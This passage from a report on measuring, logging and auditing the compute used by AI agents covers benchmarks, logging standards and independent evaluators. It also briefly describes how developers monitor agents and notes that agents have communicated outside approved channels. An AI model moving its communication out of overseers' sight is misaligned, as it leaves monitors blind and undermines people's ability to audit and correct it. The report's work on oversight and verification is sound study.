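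The budgets in the table count all tokens, both read and written. Where the usual budget is a range, the table gives the upper end.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget | Budget in this study | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (specialist knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
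| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The extra tokens helped a great deal in mathematics and on specialist questions, but added little in software engineering, where evaluators already give models large budgets. Oddly, 625 times the usual budget made almost no difference on HealthBench. The 11.7-point gain on FrontierMath is less reliable than it looks, because the test used only 12 problems. The gain amounts to about 1.4 more problems solved per model, and it varied widely between models.

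These curves tend to rise and then flatten, like those in Ruiloba Portilla's analysis, but they often flatten only at very large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak if a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point. By that standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on a set of 71 hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million.

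Newer models generally gained more from large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while later ones mostly kept improving, so a token count means little without the name of the model. Models also gained more from a larger budget when they received feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when models were told whether their answers were right and 8.3 points when they were not. In mathematics, a proof checker could provide this feedback.

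McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath it raised the average only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse with ten attempts than with one. For hard mathematics, the length of an attempt seems to matter more than the number of attempts.

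The ten attempts were independent, whereas OpenAI's agents exchanged messages. The largest budget in the study, 100 million tokens for a simulated attack on a computer network, is also less than a thousandth of the 130 billion output tokens that OpenAI reported for Navier–Stokes.

### The budget at which people catch up

METR proposed a measure in July that compares agents with people who have the same amount of money to spend. It calls this the expenditure horizon:

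expenditure horizon = the largest budget at which agents make at least as much progress as people

Agents tend to do better than people on small budgets because they find the easy improvements quickly. Then they run out of ideas, while people continue to make progress.

METR's example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Since 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of them and had a language model estimate the effort behind each record. METR concluded that a 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then had six models start from a March 2026 record of about 86 seconds and spend up to $10,000 each on tokens and chips over five days.

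Claude Opus 4.8 had a horizon of $3,300. At that budget, the agent and a person would each make training about 1.3% faster, and with more money the person would do better. The horizon was $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and zero for two older models, whose apparent gains disappeared when METR reran their solutions. For the newer models, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same speedup, so each extra dollar added less than the one before.

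These horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human effort. If a 1% improvement costs a person only $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120. If it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400, which is more than METR spent on any run. The estimate leaves out spending on chips, but this probably matters little. Each of the two contributors had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and one of them told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

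In a later note on metrics, METR points out that the expenditure horizon has no finite value if agents beat people at every budget. The metric also works best where progress comes in small, regular steps, as in the speedrun. For Navier–Stokes, nobody knows how far mathematicians would have got with a few million dollars' worth of their time, and a partial proof is hard to score.

### One agent against several on an equal budget

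A group of agents usually uses more compute than a single agent and may do better only for that reason. Two studies from 2026 tried to remove this advantage and reached different conclusions.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave one agent the same limit on thinking tokens as a whole group. Thinking tokens are the ones a model uses for reasoning before it answers. The Stanford researchers tested four models on FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require several facts to be combined. The groups had five designs:

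- sequential, where agents work through the steps of a plan one after another
- subtasks, where agents work on parts of the question at the same time
- roles, where agents act as solver, skeptic and so on
- debate, where two agents answer and then criticize each other
- ensemble, where agents answer independently and a judge picks the best answer

The table shows average accuracy over all models and both benchmarks, in percent.

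| Thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The single agent matched or beat the groups at every budget except 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. But by 10,000 tokens, three of the five group designs had almost caught up.

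Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with a result from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent has in its context, and M the messages that agents in a group pass on. Because the agents write M from C, M cannot contain more information about the answer:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. An agent that used C perfectly could therefore never do worse than one that saw only M. Real models use long or confusing contexts imperfectly, so messages can help by filtering out irrelevant material. To test this, Tran and Kiela replaced part of the context with random words. The single agent did better when they replaced 30% of the context, but the sequential group did clearly better when they replaced 70%.

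The other study favors groups. At a student workshop of ACL, a computational linguistics conference, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, presented tests of Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. They estimated how long each method would occupy the chips, including the time it takes to move the model's weights out of memory. The model scored 64.3% when it answered once. With up to about 20 times the compute, the best scores were:

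- 68.7% for self-consistency, where the model answers many times and the most common answer wins
- 70.0% for debate
- 71.4% for mixture-of-agents, where several copies answer, further copies combine the answers, and a last copy gives the final one

Debate scored 1.3 points higher than self-consistency, and mixture-of-agents scored 2.7 points higher. Those leads are small for a test of 1,000 questions, where a score near 70% has a margin of error of about 2.8 points either way. All the methods answered the same questions, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but debate's lead could easily be due to chance.

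The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they compared groups of agents with different single-agent baselines. Tran and Kiela's single agent could spend its whole budget on one continuous chain of reasoning. Wunderlich and colleagues' single model was Llama 3.1, which is not trained to reason at such length. It could use more compute only by answering again or by revising its answer, and revising lowered its score. The studies also used different kinds of questions. A detail lost in a message between agents can ruin an answer that depends on four linked facts, whereas comparing several answers is a good way to catch mistakes on a multiple-choice test.

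Neither study tested anything close to thousands of agents working for days. Tran and Kiela stopped at 10,000 thinking tokens per question, but OpenAI's agents wrote about 13 million tokens each on average. Wunderlich and colleagues' best mixture-of-agents made about 16 model calls per question. All the questions had short, known answers, and no agent could run an experiment.

An equal-budget test would also be impossible to run at OpenAI's scale. At the 41 to 95 tokens a second estimated earlier, one agent would need 43 to 100 years to write 130 billion tokens. OpenAI could use that much compute within days only by running many agents at once, even if each token contributed less than it would have in a single chain of reasoning. That much text would also exceed any model's context window, so the conditions under which Tran and Kiela found messages useful probably applied.

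### Compute that a token count misses

The experiments that agents launch can use most of the compute in AI research. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) reports how well agents use the chips for such experiments. It has nine research tasks, most with four simulated H100s. The simulated chips replay recorded jobs at their original speed and return the original results, so an eight-hour job still takes eight hours but needs no real chip.

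In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 had to choose among nine optimizers, which are methods for adjusting a model's weights during training. It was clear within half an hour that eight of them could not meet the requirements. A careful engineer would have stopped those eight and finished in 4.0 hours. Opus trained every candidate to the end, which took 50 training runs and 19.0 hours. Its answer was right, and the chips were busy 93% of the time.

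The tokens for that run cost about $2, while four chips for 19 hours would cost about $520 at cloud prices. A regulator who looked only at tokens would have seen less than half of 1% of the cost. In METR's speedrun tests, experiments accounted for around 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. Tokens may account for most of the compute behind a pen-and-paper proof like OpenAI's, but they would be a poor measure of the compute used by a group of the same size trying to improve AI models.

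A count of chip-hours includes the experiments but does not show how many were useful. Without help, the eight models in ComputeWise used 52% of their chip time for work the answer needed and 22% for work it did not need, and left the chips idle for the other 26%. Asking two of the models to keep every chip busy raised their share of unneeded work from 21% to 26%. In another task, three runs by Opus completed the same 16 training jobs and reached supported answers, but the fastest held the chips for 6.9 chip-hours and the slowest for 14.7.

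Better management can remove much of this waste. Pakhomov and colleagues wrote a program that makes the agent plan which jobs the answer needs and then stops any job that becomes unnecessary. Across five models, it removed over 80% of the extra time. A company that adopted a similar program could do just as much research and report much less compute.

Pakhomov and colleagues kept only tasks on which the waste remained after simple fixes, so their exact percentages should not be applied to other research. Tokens are also not always that cheap. With the program, a GPT-6 Astra run cost between $18 and $183 in tokens, though even $183 would buy only about 27 hours on one H100 at the study's prices.

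### Agents that left their budget unspent

A planned budget can also overstate how much work agents do. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with "shadow evaluations". The team, led from Princeton University, took the main research questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for tokens, and separate credits for chips. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would a submission to a leading conference.

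The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments, and the reviewers liked their initial ideas. But the agents dropped their best ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Neither agent started again when its own automated reviews kept recommending rejection.

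One agent used just over a third of its token budget and the other about 40%, although the researchers had encouraged them to use the rest. Using more would probably not have saved the papers. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, it used up the $3,000 in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes. More reasoning did help somewhat, since earlier trials with reasoning switched off had produced worse papers.

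This study is small, and newer models have since overtaken the ones it tested. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and some of the researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. Their summary, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, also distinguishes open-ended research from tasks where success is easy to check, on which agents do much better. If agents made half of all research work a hundred times faster and left the other half unchanged, research as a whole would go only about twice as fast.

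A proof is easier to check than a research paper, which may partly explain why OpenAI's agents succeeded. OpenAI's staff also helped them with decisions that the agents in the shadow evaluations made badly, such as when to switch to another line of work. Without that help, which no compute figure includes, the same 130 billion tokens might have achieved much less.

### What a compute figure can support

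A complete figure for the compute that agents used puts an upper limit on their effort. If a company's agents used a billion tokens and 1,000 chip-hours in a month, a regulator could rule out a search on the scale of the Navier–Stokes run that month. The figure does not limit what the agents could have found, since a better model or a good idea can achieve more with the same compute.

Compute figures are also useful for comparing runs that are otherwise alike. METR could rank six models on the speedrun because they had the same starting point, tools and maximum budget. The two Navier–Stokes results would be much harder to compare, even with full compute figures from both teams. Alpöge and Buckmaster announced theirs ten weeks after OpenAI published its proof, so they could have learned from it.

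Compute cannot serve as a direct measure of results. OpenAI may have used more tokens on its other problems than on Navier–Stokes, yet Navier–Stokes was the one Millennium problem it announced it had solved. The cost of one success is a poor guide too, unless it includes the failures. For independent attempts, METR's note on metrics gives the formula:

expected cost of a success = cost of one attempt ÷ probability of success

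One successful run is not enough to estimate the average cost of a success, because that cost depends on how often such runs succeed. Suppose the "millions of dollars" that Axios reported means $5 million. A success would then cost an average of $10 million if such runs succeed half the time, and $100 million if they succeed one time in twenty.

OpenAI published how the probability of success changes with compute for an earlier result, on a geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős. Doing the same for Navier–Stokes would mean repeating the run several times at different sizes, which would be expensive. Reporting how far each group had got after every 10 billion tokens would be cheaper, but less informative than separate runs with smaller budgets. As METR notes, an agent that expects to work for a week may choose a different strategy from one that expects to work for a day.

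## What to log about agents and their messages, and who can check it

To report how far each group had got after every 10 billion tokens, a company would need records that link those tokens to particular agents, models and times. It has to collect these records during the run, because it may not be able to reconstruct them afterwards. Someone outside the company also has to be able to check them, or the public will still have to take the figures on trust.

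### What a usable record contains

An agent works by calling a model over and over. In each call the model reads some text and writes some more, and then the agent may use a tool, start a job on other chips or send a message. A usable log has one entry per call, with:

- the agent's identifier, and that of the agent or person who started it
- the exact version of the model
- new input tokens, cached tokens and output tokens, counted separately
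- any tool the agent used and any job it launched, with the job's chip-hours
- the start and end times

Each message needs its own log entry, with an identifier, the sender, all the recipients and the time. OpenAI could fill most of the gaps in its account of the Navier–Stokes run by adding up entries like these.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, already covers part of the list. It records each timed step, such as a model call, as a span. Spans from the same task form a trace, and a span can include a reference to the span that started it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines the field names for AI agents.

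| Item | In the OpenTelemetry conventions? |
|---|---|
| Agent | Yes: identifier, name and version |
| Who started the agent | No separate field, only the links between spans |
| Model version | Names of the requested and responding models, but no hash of the weights |
| Tokens | Yes: input, output, cache writes and cache reads |
| Tool calls | Yes |
| Jobs launched | Only the tool call that launched the job, not its chip-hours |
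| Messages between agents | No fields for sender and recipients |
| Text that the model read and wrote | Optional |

The only fields that the OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions always require are the type of operation and the provider's name. Token counts are recommended but not required, so a log without any would still conform. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reported that the conventions moved to their own repository in June and still had no official release on August 21.

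It can be hard to find out which agent started which. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system whose five agents use OpenTelemetry but each write a separate log. To follow one request, engineers have to join the logs of every agent it reached, which would be a serious project with 10,000 agents. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) cites research showing that different ways of delegating a task can leave identical logs. For example, if two agents each ask a third to run the same test, and it runs the test once, the log may not show whose request it was carrying out.

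Some tools already add the missing message fields. ReDel records messages and the relationships that form as agents start other agents, according to *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026). Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues built another tool on OpenTelemetry, described in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026). It creates one span when an agent sends a message and another when an agent receives it. Both spans contain the sender, the recipient, the channel, the message's identifier and a hash of its text. An auditor who later obtains the text can use the hash to check whether it has changed.

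The same tool can also deliberately delay or drop messages. In ChatDev, where agents with different roles write software together, Seyedghorban and colleagues delayed a single message by one second. Runs took 59 seconds longer on average, though the median increase was only 6.6 seconds. Some of that is probably ordinary variation between runs, since agents rarely do a task the same way twice. The result is still a good reason to record times, because a late message can add agent-hours without adding useful work.

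### One message and 50 readers

Suppose an agent writes a 1,000-token message and 50 other agents read it. Each reader then takes 20 more steps with the message still in its context. The table counts only the message's own tokens, at GPT-6 Astra's list prices.

| Stage | Messages | Output tokens | New input tokens | Cache reads | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent writes the message | 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | $0.05 |
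| 50 agents read it | 0 | 0 | 50,000 | 0 | $0.50 |
| Each takes 20 more steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 | $1.00 |

A 1,000-token message adds one to the message count and 1,000 to the output token count. But writing it accounts for only about 3% of its cost, and reading it for the first time takes roughly 50 times as many operations as writing it.

The gap widens as groups grow. If each of n agents writes one message to all the others, the number of readings is:

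readings = n × (n − 1)

If each agent in a group of 50 sends one message to all the others, the 50 messages produce 2,450 readings. A group of 100 sends twice as many messages but produces 9,900 readings, about four times as many. If 10,000 agents each sent one 1,000-token message this way, they would read about 100 billion tokens in total, not far below the whole output of the Navier–Stokes run.

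OpenAI's 2.7 million messages would be read 2.7 million times if each had one recipient, but 27 billion times if each went to everyone in a single group of 10,000 agents. The number of readings is just as unclear for the 9,500 messages in the alphaXiv experiment. To count readings, a company has to record each message's recipients, and each model call should list the identifiers of the messages in its input. Without that list, the tokens of a message included in 50 calls can't be separated from the rest of those calls' input totals.

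### Tracing an idea to its source

A reader can also use message records to divide a run's compute among its lines of work. In an invented run, agents use a billion tokens on three approaches to a theorem: 400 million on simulations, 350 million on a pen-and-paper argument and 250 million on searching the literature. The pen-and-paper agents find the proof. The log records that one of them read a message from the simulation agents at hour 30, when those agents had used 150 million tokens.

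Working backwards from the proof, the reader can link 500 million tokens to it: 350 million used by the pen-and-paper agents and 150 million used for simulations before the message from hour 30. The other 500 million still count towards the run's total but have no recorded connection to the proof. A laboratory planning a similar run would learn that the literature search made no visible contribution, and that somebody should look closely at that message.

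Such a trace shows only what could have influenced the proof, because an agent may read a message and ignore it. In a group where every agent reads everything, the trace would link nearly all the earlier work to the result and be useless. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) compares existing systems and concludes that none of them explains how messages, tools, memory and evidence together shape an agent's answer. Hashes don't help much with tracing ideas either, because they match only exact copies and agents usually reword what they have read.

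The log also has to include people. OpenAI's staff carried insights from one group to another by writing new prompts. A log of only the agents' messages would show no contact between the groups, and a reader would conclude that the winning group had thought of everything itself. The simplest solution is to log each new prompt as a message, with the staff member as the sender and the sources of its contents attached. If agents share files, the log needs a similar entry for each file they write or open.

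### Storage, privacy and the cost of monitoring

The logs would fit on an ordinary hard drive. At about four characters per token, the 130 billion output tokens come to roughly half a terabyte of plain text. The numbers logged for each call take up less space. If each call wrote 1,000 tokens, there were 130 million calls, and at a kilobyte each, their records would fill 130 gigabytes.

The volume of data becomes hard to manage only if a company stores the model's full input at every call. The optional text field in the OpenTelemetry conventions does this by recording the whole chat history given to the model. If OpenAI's agents processed as much input as those in the finance study, the log would grow to about 50 terabytes, most of it repeated text. A company could avoid this by storing each piece of text once and referring to it by its hash.

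OpenTelemetry lets whoever runs the system decide how long to keep the log. It seems sensible to keep the numbers for years and the text for a shorter time, since the text is larger and more sensitive. OpenTelemetry warns that the text fields are likely to contain personal information. In a mathematics run the risk is more commercial, because full transcripts would show competitors how an unreleased model reasons. A company could give a regulator the numbers and hashes, and let inspectors read selected transcripts on its premises.

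Agents have communicated outside approved channels, as on the German wiki, so a log of approved channels can be incomplete.

Companies therefore monitor what agents do as well as what they send. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) put the overhead of this monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, and warned that it varies substantially between workloads. OpenAI's small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token it writes and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which read the reasoning and the sequence of actions. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. Before the summer, this monitoring did not cover every run in which models used tools.

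At that rate, one company could report 120 units of compute for a run and another 100 for identical work, depending on whether they included the monitors. Reports should list monitoring compute separately. The ratio of monitoring compute to the run's other compute would also be informative, although a low ratio could mean either careless monitoring or an efficient detector.

### Two studies of real records

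Even people with full access to their own systems have trouble recovering what agents did. *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (Alzahrani, 2026) reports on a physician's own use, over 115 days, of a persistent agent, one that keeps its memory and files between sessions. The usable logs show activity on 96 of those days, which is a lower bound because the logs start two days late and many are incomplete or unreadable. Software could parse only 3,194 of the main agent's 4,309 session files. The activity figures cover only the main agent, although the system had folders for 17 agents.

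Active time depended on how much of each gap between recorded events counted as activity. Alzahrani added up the gaps, capping each at 30 minutes, and got 580 hours. A 60-minute cap gave 674 hours, 16% more, from the same log.

Detailed token records existed only for May 1 to 25, when the system used 74 million tokens, 83% of them cache reads and 1% output. The total was 98 times the output, by coincidence the same ratio as in the finance study. Two honest reports of the same work can easily disagree if they define input tokens differently. Alzahrani counts 10.7 million input tokens, excluding cached ones. The OpenTelemetry conventions include cached tokens, which would raise the count to 73.2 million. Outsiders can't recheck these figures yet, because Alzahrani withheld the raw logs for privacy reasons and was still preparing a version without personal details.

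The other study, *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026), covers many more people but relies on guesses about which of them were using agents. It examined a Harvard research cluster from July 7 to August 1, 2026, when 1,611 users submitted about 7.1 million jobs. It linked agents to 19.5% of users, 55.8% of submitted jobs and 42.7% of GPU-hours (GPUs are the chips that run most AI programs). If the 42.7% applies to the whole cluster, it amounts to about 309,000 GPU-hours in less than four weeks.

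Agents and people on this cluster share accounts, so the job records don't show which of them submitted a job. Zheng and colleagues instead looked at the login computers, where users prepare and submit their work. They traced each running program back through the chain of programs that had started it. If the chain led to a known coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, they labeled the activity as the agent's. If it led to a person's terminal without passing through an agent, they labeled the activity as human, and they left out everything else.

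This method is reasonable for identifying who uses agents, but the 55.8% figure is less certain. The paper sometimes attributes those jobs to agents and sometimes to users who run agents. If the second description is right, the figure would include jobs that those users submitted by hand, and the true share for agents would be lower. The method could also undercount agents, because it misses unfamiliar ones and programs that finish between two samples. Heavy users of the cluster may also be the people most likely to adopt agents, so the figures don't show how much extra work agents caused.

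Agents' share of GPU-hours is a better measure of their compute than their share of jobs. About a third of agents' jobs ended within a minute, against 9% of people's, and agents canceled their jobs more than four times as often, so counting jobs exaggerates how much computing they do. Zheng and colleagues want clusters to recognize agents as a separate kind of user. An AI company could easily do this in its own systems by giving every agent its own credentials.

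### Who could check a developer's figure

The table lists the candidates for checking the compute figure of a run.

| Checker | What it can see | What it cannot see | Are compute records within its remit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud operator | Chip-hours, chip types, electricity, bills | Which run or agent used the chips | Only for billing |
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal tools and systems | Customer data, legal advice, some details of model design | Only as far as its risk assessments need them |
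| Four assessors at OpenAI | Selected models, code, data and monitoring systems | Anything outside the agreed scope | Not in any of the announced assessments |
| Technical verification | Whether logged calls are genuine | Calls missing from the log | This would be its purpose, but no law requires it |

#### Cloud and chip operators

A cloud operator keeps its own records, which the developer cannot edit. But its bills, like the sales orders in *The Two-Ledger Model*, don't show which piece of work a charge was for. FOCUS, a common billing format, has a version due in December 2026 that is meant to cover AI tokens and identify the person or agent behind a charge. Even that won't identify a run, since one agent may work on many tasks. The new version will also help little if a developer rents bare chips and runs its own model on them, because the operator then has no tokens to count.

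An operator's records are most useful when compared with the developer's. Suppose the invoices for a quarter show 2 million chip-hours and the developer's logs account for 1.7 million. The other 300,000 may be idle time, failed jobs or work that nobody logged, and an auditor can ask which. *The Two-Ledger Model* tests this kind of comparison in a simulation. The comparison estimated deliberately hidden spending to within 0.24 percentage points and found errors in the provider's bills, though a real company's records would be messier than the simulation's synthetic data.

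A company that owns its data centers has no cloud operator to ask. Its electricity supplier can measure how much power it uses but can't see what the chips are doing. A chipmaker generally knows how many chips it sold, which puts an upper limit on the compute a company can have but doesn't show how the company divides it.

#### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators work inside the company, so they could in principle read the logs. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR employees had received access to internal systems, broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to publish, and says that evaluators get deep access instead.

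METR has used Anthropic's compute data to study how fast the company's models are improving, so it can evidently obtain such data when a question calls for it. The limit on access to model design details is more of a problem, because an evaluator who doesn't know a model's number of active parameters can check the tokens and chip-hours but can't convert the tokens into operations. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but it generally tries to share such details after internal approval when there is a strong reason. METR can publish without Anthropic's consent, apart from narrow redactions, and can say publicly if it finds the redactions excessive.

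OpenAI's arrangement, announced on November 16, is narrower. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes how the firms divide the work. METR examines alignment and monitoring, mainly in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire analyzes models during training. Transluce reviews the company's alignment tests in a pilot that its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes as six weeks long. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models subvert their developers' controls.

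Nobody is assigned to check compute. Apollo Research comes closest, because its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) includes subversion during internal use among its four subjects, and an investigator can hardly study that without records of what agents did. But according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods, so a run from September could easily fall outside it.

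Apollo can talk only to employees OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest others. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it cannot publish what they say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a published token count left out the failed groups, Apollo might be unable to report it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Access to compute records would be an obvious addition, since reading them takes far less time than judging whether a model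 is aligned.

#### Technical verification

The alternative to trusting people is to test the log itself. At the end of a run, the developer would publish a hash of the whole log, which commits it to that version. An inspector would then pick calls at random, give the logged input to the logged checkpoint, and calculate whether that model could plausibly have written the logged output. If a share f of the entries is false and the inspector checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false entry is:

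P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of a log's entries are false, checking 300 entries at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. This would take very little compute, even for a log with 130 million calls. But the inspector needs access to the weights of every checkpoint, which a company would allow only on its own premises. The inspector also has to tolerate small numerical differences between chips. OpenAI has published nothing of this kind for the Navier–Stokes run. Audits are due in Illinois from 2028, but the auditors may have no figure for inference compute to test.

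An inspector who samples the log also cannot find calls that the developer never logged. To detect those, the inspector has to compare the log with the company's total chip-hours, and a single run is a small share of that total. A company with 500,000 H100s has 44 million chip-hours available in 88 hours. Writing the Navier–Stokes output took 0.15 to 1.5 million chip-hours, or 0.3 to 3% of the total, by the earlier estimate for a model with a trillion active parameters. An inspector who could account for 95% of the company's chip time might therefore still miss a run of that size.
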